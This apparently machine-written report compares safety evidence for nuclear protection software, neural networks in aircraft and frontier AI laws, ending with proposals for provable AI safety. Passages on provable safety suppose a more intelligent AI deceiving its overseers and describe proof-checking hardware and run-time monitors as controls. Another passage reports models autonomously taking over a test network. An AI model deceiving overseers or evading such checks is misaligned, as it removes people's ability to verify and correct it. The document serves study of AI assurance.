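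If a plant needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ to prevent a large release, ONR expects a simple hardware backup, as at Sizewell B. It may accept two different computer systems instead, but only as a special case, because researchers still have no agreed way to show that two complex programs fail independently. The 1998 study group suggested assuming that a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Two programs that each fail on one demand in a thousand would then fail together on about one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if they failed independently. The group also recommended against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because these networks can behave unpredictably.

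The supporters of statistical testing have largely won the argument that began at Sizewell B. ONR now highly recommends such testing in its principles, although the case for the software must still depend mainly on other evidence. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, while 7,000 are enough for the 50% confidence that a plant's risk calculation may use. Testers have to choose the demands at random and return the system to the same state before each one. The method works only for systems that respond to separate demands, not for programs that control a process continuously.

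Hinkley Point C, a new plant in Somerset, is due to have evidence from both statistical testing and formal proof. In 2017, its owner, EDF, planned to run 50,000 tests on the final protection software, according to *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, by the University of Bristol, which developed much of the method. At the Sizewell B pace of five minutes per test, this would take almost six months. In 2020, EDF's project also hired the engineering company Atkins to analyze the software with MALPAS. Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof ever completed with the tool, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020).

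### The American approach

For software, the NRC has relied more on diversity than on a reliability figure. Under a policy dating from 1993, applicants assume that a common error disables the protection software during each accident the plant must withstand. If this would defeat a safety function, they must provide a different means of protecting the plant. This analysis does not require knowing how often the software fails. In 2023 the commissioners also let applicants use risk analysis to argue that a particular function needs less diversity.

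The full risk assessment still needs a failure probability, and the NRC has paid for research on how to estimate one. The NRC's 2011 report *A Large Scale Validation of a Methodology for Assessing Software Reliability* tested twelve measures on a digital module typical of a nuclear plant. The measures included errors per line of code, the completeness of the requirements and the maturity of the developer's organization. Researchers used each measure to predict the module's reliability, then compared the predictions with an estimate from operating data. The measures differed in accuracy, and some might cost too much for the benefit. According to the foreword, the NRC's reviews at the time did not assess software reliability quantitatively. Studies for the agency in 2013 and 2017 examined statistical models and the kind of testing that Britain uses.

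### Turning a proof into a probability

Some researchers would use Rushby's idea of a probability that software is perfect to quantify how much a proof adds to confidence in the software. Suppose a proof and other checks make an assessor 90% confident that a program is perfect, and it then passes 5,000 realistic tests. If it has a fault, the worst case is one that appears on about one demand in 5,000, since the tests would probably have exposed a more frequent fault and a rarer one would cause fewer failures. Such a fault has a 37% chance of escaping the tests. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most about 0.1 × 0.37 × 1/5,000, divided by the 94% chance of passing the tests, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. This is less than a tenth of ONR's floor, but it is an average over the assessor's doubts, not a limit that holds with high confidence. The 90% is the weak point, because it would be as hard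 to support as the corresponding figure for aircraft software. Regulators do not appear to have accepted such a probability as evidence. ONR says advances in software engineering might one day justify a claim below 10⁻⁴, but for now it applies the floor even to software with a formal proof.

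## Neural networks in aircraft: what European and US certifiers ask for

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on thousands or millions of stored numbers, called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied one possible use in aircraft, a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers would train such a network on photographs in which people had marked the runway.

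### Why DO-178C does not fit

Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements detailed enough to program from, then trace each one to the code. For the landing aid, they could write a high-level requirement for how accurately it should locate the runway. But nobody can describe in pixels what every runway looks like, so the photographs have to replace the detailed requirements. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a new standard explains that people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace it to what the system is supposed to do.

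Structural coverage also loses its value. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops of multiplication and addition that run in full on every image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. A developer could reach full coverage with one photo of a runway on a sunny day, without learning how the network handles rain.

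DO-333 doesn't solve the problem, because a proof also needs an exact requirement.

### The replacement rules

EASA bases its approach on "learning assurance," which extends development assurance to the training data and the training process. Developers should find and correct errors in both, and show that the network will perform well enough on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA set this out in a series of concept papers. It describes the second edition as its first set of usable objectives, but not as definitive guidance. Applicants can use it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

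EASA also sorts AI applications by how much human involvement they have. At AI level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from software levels A to E.

| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on machine learning at AI levels 1 and 2 | In use since March 2024, not binding |
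| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI | Appeared on June 3, 2026; comments were due by August 12 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Appeared on November 10, 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal | Applies the general requirements to particular fields of aviation | Due in 2026, but still to come in September |
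| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026 |

NPA 2025-07 proposes rules that would put the EU's AI Act into effect in aviation. When it appeared, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal.

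ED-324 and ARP6983 are two names for one standard that EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing together. Their joint committee began work in 2019. A ballot of SAE members in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

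EASA worries about whether the draft will be ready in time to support the new European rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers work rather than on the trained network. Graydon and Holloway earlier made the same criticism of DO-178C. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained network, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

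### What developers must show

The developer of the landing aid would first define its operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometers of visibility. All later evidence is relative to this definition. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on defining the domain for the whole system and deriving the network's domain from it.

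The photographs have to represent that domain. If the domain includes snow, the photographs must include it too, and someone has to check that their labels are correct. Developers record where each photograph came from and how they trained each version of the network. Because an error in the network has no faulty line of code behind it, engineers can use these records to look for its cause in the data.

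EASA also asks for a "quantifiable" limit on how much worse the network might perform on new inputs than on the examples. It asks for tests of robustness too, such as whether a little noise in the image changes where the network locates the runway. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones in the aircraft, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. They have to show that the conversion did not degrade the network.

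After approval, the operator has to watch for conditions that drift away from the training data. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests asking applicants how they would detect such drift, declining performance and misuse. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

Practical methods for much of this are still under development. EASA oversaw a two-year research project on representative data, performance on new inputs and robustness. The project identified and assessed some methods and tools, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). EASA had already described performance on new inputs as the main challenge in 2021, in a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021).

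### How many images a probability claim needs

The simplest way to limit a network's error rate is to test the finished network on images that played no part in its training. Suppose testers draw n images at random from the operating domain and count the errors. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

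chance ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an estimate within 10⁻³ of the truth, with 99% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.01. This gives:

n = ln(200) / (2 × 10⁻⁶) = 2.65 million images

If the network then gets 1% of the images wrong, the true error rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a network that is wrong half the time. For one that is wrong about 1% of the time, about 66,000 images would be enough. To show only that the rate is below 10⁻³, testers need about 4,600 images with no errors, the same number as for the shutdown demands at Sizewell B.

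Developers would prefer to draw conclusions from the training images too, since they have so many. This is harder because the training program chose the weights that did best on those images, so a good result may reflect the choice. A generalization bound deals with this by requiring the inequality to hold at once for every network that training could have produced. If there are M of them, the chance of a misleading result is up to M times as large:

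n = ln(200M) / (2ε²)

A very small network might have 13,305 weights of 32 bits each, which allows 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ different networks. For the same accuracy of 10⁻³, the formula requires about 148 billion images. A camera taking ten a second would need almost 470 years to collect them. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but for large networks these are often still too loose to be useful.

In 2020, EASA and Daedalean examined such bounds in the first of two joint studies. They found that a theoretical guarantee was possible in principle, but that most available bounds were too loose for large networks, so measured performance on separate data remained essential. The study's most influential result was a W-shaped development process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests going up the other. The W adds a second V for preparing data, training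 the network and checking what it learned. Both EASA and the ED-324 committee adopted this process. In the second study, in 2021, EASA and Daedalean applied it to a system that spots other aircraft, and covered the move to flight hardware and ways to explain the network's outputs.

Even 2.65 million test images may be much weaker evidence than they seem if they come from only 2,650 landings, with a thousand images of each. Images from one landing show the same runway in the same weather, so in the worst case each landing counts as a single independent sample, and the estimate is accurate only to within about three percentage points.

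A low error rate per image can also mean a high failure rate per hour. At ten images a second, a network that is wrong on one image in a thousand makes 36 errors an hour. A designer could have the aircraft ignore any reading that disagrees with the ones around it, so that only three wrong images in a row cause a failure. If errors were independent, that would happen about once in 28,000 hours. But consecutive images are almost identical, so glare that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next. If one wrong image in a thousand starts a run of at least three, the failure happens about once in 28 hours.

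The committee that wrote DO-178B rejected numerical estimates of software errors, but they are being used again for machine learning. A committee presentation on ED-324 describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some error accepted. Numerical estimates can support a claim of one error in a thousand images, but not a rate anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

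### What a network verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the network's output satisfies the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not.

Most of the networks that researchers have verified consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units. The first computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, which must never exceed 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the sum is at most 2. Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives a tighter bound. For x ≥ 0 the second unit gives zero and the output is x, while for x < 0 the first gives zero and the output is −x. The output therefore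 never exceeds 1, which proves the condition.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, so a practical verifier has to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

The best-known test used a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and 300 units in six layers. Each had 13,305 weights, as in the example above. The five possible outputs were a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict."

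In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier named Reluplex. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for the 42 networks the property applied to, in about eight hours of computing. It found an input that violated another property, and some checks ran out of time.

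The ten properties did not include avoiding a collision, which depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed this complete loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew straight. They still found cases in which the networks steered the drone into a collision. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered properties that were easy to write down.

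Engineers can get around this by checking a network against the table, which gives the right advice for each situation. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed using a network where they could verify it and keeping the table for the rest. Engineers can't check a camera-based landing aid this way because it has no such table.

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, published a study of formal methods for learning assurance. They used the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from recent sensor readings. Engineers know enough about bearings to state some requirements for the network exactly. For instance, the estimate should not go up if the signs of wear increase, and a small error in a reading should change it only slightly. Collins submitted versions of the network with roughly 60,000 to 260,000 weights to an international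 competition for verifiers. EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods could provide evidence for several of EASA's objectives, above all on robustness, but that scale limited their use.

The size of network that verifiers can handle has grown quickly. Since 2022, the competition's problems have included an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But each proof covers less. A proof about ACAS Xu could cover every encounter in which another aircraft approached from ahead, while a proof about the image classifier covers one photograph and slight changes to some of its pixels. Thousands of such proofs would show that the classifier is stable around those photographs, but not that it would classify a new one correctly.

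The verified network may also differ slightly from the one that runs, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved the network robust on those inputs. An applicant under DO-333 would have to show that the proof holds for the network that runs, as with any proof about source code. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, formal analysis of networks is one of the methods being explored for meeting EASA's objectives, so a developer cannot yet count on such a proof to replace a test.

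### Which software levels certifiers will consider

For now, certifiers will consider machine learning at software levels C and D, where a malfunction would have major or minor effects, respectively. EASA initially accepts no neural networks in level A or B components. The first edition of ED-324 goes no higher than level C, and the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The FAA prefers to start with level D functions and expand as it gains experience.

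These limits depend on getting the severity right, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS.

The FAA has already agreed to one application at level D, a Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this kind of evidence for showing compliance. The FAA did not relax the requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

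An FAA study from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, covers research from 2021 to 2024 on more demanding uses, including autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It concluded that such uses need significant advances in assurance methods and certification, and recommended new standards specific to AI. Among the techniques it assessed was run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system during flight and can hand control to a backup. If the monitor and the backup are conventional software, engineers can develop them under DO-178C. As with the shut-off function on the AI-controlled tank, the monitor must be able to recognize danger by simpler means. A monitor can easily check that a commanded turn is within the aircraft's limits, but to check that the landing aid has found the real runway, it would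 need another way to find the runway.

The FAA has also sponsored research on level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them from GE Aerospace, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the center line of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and the autopilot steers. The researchers chose level A to test their method on a demanding case, after an easier trial at level D.

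Paul and colleagues' method replaces the objectives of DO-178C with an argument that the system has three properties. The FAA and NASA are considering this approach as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. The developers must have understood what the system should do, the system must do it in all foreseeable conditions, and anything else it does must be harmless. The third property is especially difficult to show for a neural network, because nobody can list what else it has learned. The design has cameras on the nose and both wings, which protects it against a dirty lens, but snow could hide the center line from all three. Paul and colleagues call the results promising and say the method needs further work. Their report does not represent FAA policy.

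## Frontier AI: what laws, bills and company commitments require

Laws on frontier AI apply to a model as a whole, because the same model may draft a letter and search for flaws in a bank's software. These laws specify amounts of computing power, company revenues, numbers of deaths and days in which to report an incident. But neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York limit how probable a disaster may be or require a formal proof.

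### The European Union

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as a nuclear engineer would, but sets no limit on either. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must test it with tools "reflecting the state of the art," assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

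A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* notes that US companies have signed it. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a lower tier might be explaining published laboratory methods, and a higher one might be guiding a novice through the whole process.

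Signatories also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may give a percentage, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they wrote and justified themselves. The Code lists techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behavior as a possible safeguard, but signatories do not have to use them. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a proof.

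Each signatory sends its criteria and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, and normally has independent evaluators test the model. The Commission does not approve models before release, but it can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

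### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

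The law defines the event's severity with numbers, 50 deaths and $1 billion, but its only standard for likelihood is "foreseeable and material." A one in ten chance of such an event would surely meet that standard, but lawyers could dispute whether one in a million does. Britain's nuclear regulator uses numbers for both severity and likelihood in its targets for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

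The words "single incident" also narrow the definition. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws include these words but the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, does not.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds itself, just as a company can write its own requirements for a Common Criteria evaluation. But in a Common Criteria evaluation, an accredited laboratory then examines the product, whereas SB 53 only requires developers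 to disclose how they use outside assessors. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a company ignoring its own framework, but nobody can use SB 53 to block a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

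### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI.

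Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have auditors before there are standards to check against. In the meantime, an auditor could check whether a company follows its own policies. Like most of the evidence under DO-178C, this would be evidence about process, but there would be no common list of objectives.

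Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations. They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and in what a developer must show before releasing a model.

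Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unusually explicit about how safe is safe enough. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The definition contains no number, but someone could calculate with it. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe:

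1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion per year

The benefits are fifty times the expected loss, so the model passes easily. It would still pass if the chance of catastrophe were one in 25, because the expected loss would be $40 billion. The definition permits more risk as a model becomes more useful, although a verifier might refuse to weigh the two so mechanically. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, by contrast, is the same however popular an airliner is.

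The July bill would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to report whether they had "substantially complied" with their own framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough. To get a license, the organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the government to approve. It could lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

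A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, renewable only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. An airliner, by contrast, cannot enter service until its manufacturer has shown that it meets the rules.

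Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to aircraft certification. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. Most of it would take effect only after 18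 months, but the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the bill, on overriding state laws.

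### Company thresholds and the "Critical" rating

The thresholds that California makes developers publish mostly come from frameworks the companies had already written, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too.

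OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical." The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both on its hardest simulated company network and published the results as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Nobody had planted a way into the network, but both models took it over without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's rating. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April.

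The test is strong evidence of a capability, but it does not give a probability of harm. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. To estimate the expected damage, an analyst would also need to know how many users would attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how well real companies would respond. The framework requires safeguards once the capability exists, whatever the answers to these questions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the framework did not keep the model off the market.

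Capability tests are much less conclusive when a model fails. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. But a model that could do so on one attempt in twenty would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and a tester might rate it harmless. An attacker could buy sixty attempts at $168 each, about $10,000 in total, and would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Many failed attacks are evidence of safety, like many failure-free hours in aviation, but only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

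Companies also set their thresholds differently. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* observes that Meta's framework requires safeguards only when a model has every capability that an attack needs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic may act when it has some of them. One company might release a model with three of the four capabilities needed for an attack as it is, while another might hold it back. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

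### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that all the leading companies agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

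A tester takes a passage and records the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model does as well as if it chose at random among four equally likely words each time. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and models that went below it would need further safeguards.

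Companies would have to agree on how to calculate perplexity, because models predict pieces of words and each company divides text in its own way. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500. Their perplexities are 4 and about 2.5, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character instead of per piece solves this.

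Perplexity is harder to relate to human ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models predicted the next token better than people did. The same models were far worse than people at most jobs, so a perplexity limit could not simply use human performance as its zero point.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company near the limit might train its model to predict the test passages slightly worse without making it worse at writing software. Kaplan also thought the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing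 tasks without improving its predictions of text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable.

Nuclear regulators also limit a stand-in for harm, core damage frequency, but the NRC's staff could estimate how often core damage would kill someone nearby. Nobody can estimate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model's perplexity falls by, say, a tenth, and a model can become more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same.

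Perplexity's one advantage over core damage frequency is that testers with access to a model can measure it directly. Core damage frequency is calculated, and the American operating record is too short to confirm the calculation. That would make perplexity more useful as a trigger than as a measure of safety, which is close to what Altman and Brockman propose. The number would determine when a company has to show that its safeguards are adequate, but not what evidence would be sufficient.

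| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the threshold | What kind | Who checks | Can a release be stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | The company | Capability tiers | AI Office and outside evaluators | Yes, but no prior approval |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | Capability thresholds | State officials; no required audit | No |
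| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 1, 2027 | The company | Capability thresholds | State oversight office | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Control standards due in January 2027 | Process | Outside auditors | No legal power |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The company | Benefits must outweigh risk (July text) | Licensed verifiers | Yes, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Commerce Department regulator | Evaluation before approval | Independent verifiers | Yes, release needs approval |
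| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government | Safety standards, possible limits on capability growth | Government evaluators | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | OpenAI | Capability levels | OpenAI, with some outside tests | Only by OpenAI |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | The companies together | A number, perhaps perplexity | To be agreed | Only by agreement |

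## Proposals to require proofs or probability limits for advanced AI

Current AI laws do not specify how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be or what evidence would show that a system is safe enough. Researchers have proposed using the two kinds of evidence that older regulators accept. Some want developers to prove that an AI system cannot cause certain harms. Others want a limit on the probability of harm and a way to check whether a system meets it.

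### The case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people could rely on an AI system's proofs without trusting the system itself, because a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. A system far more intelligent than its overseers might try to deceive them, but it cannot prove a false theorem, and a small program can check each step of any proof it offers.

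Tegmark and Omohundro propose using large neural networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite each method as ordinary code with a proof attached. They do not expect proofs about the networks themselves, whose inner workings they consider too messy. Special hardware would check each proof and block any program without one. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA, and spread it with drones. The design program would release only designs with a proof of safety, and neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones would start without a proof.

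Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the rule automatically. All makers of sufficiently powerful chips would have to take part, since one maker of unrestricted chips would give attackers a way around the system. People would still have to write the specifications, with help from AI. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials, before attempting harder ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct."

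### World model, specification and verifier

A proof about a program's output doesn't establish what the output will do to people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a model of the system's surroundings. In its approach, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A verifier then shows that the outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they violate it.

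Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid by switching power lines on and off. The specification might be that no line carries more current than its rating. The world model would contain the equations for how current shifts to other lines when one is switched off, and a range for customers' demand. Before the system could carry out a command, the verifier would have to prove that every line would stay within its rating for any demand in that range.

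Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | No model needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
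| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on eleven levels and calls for one from the top three, which means a proof or a search whose coverage is known at any point. Astrée's result for the A340 would rank near the top for its verifier but only in the middle for its specification, which covers one limited kind of error.

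The world model can be wrong even if the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, a proof that covers 1,000 commands to the grid gives a probability of safety of at least 99.9%, but for a million commands that lower bound falls to 37%. A better proof would not raise either figure, because all the remaining uncertainty is about the model.

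### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that this doubt is too large for the approach to work against the main threats from AI. He uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but the tool could not rule out a defective transistor or a problem with the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

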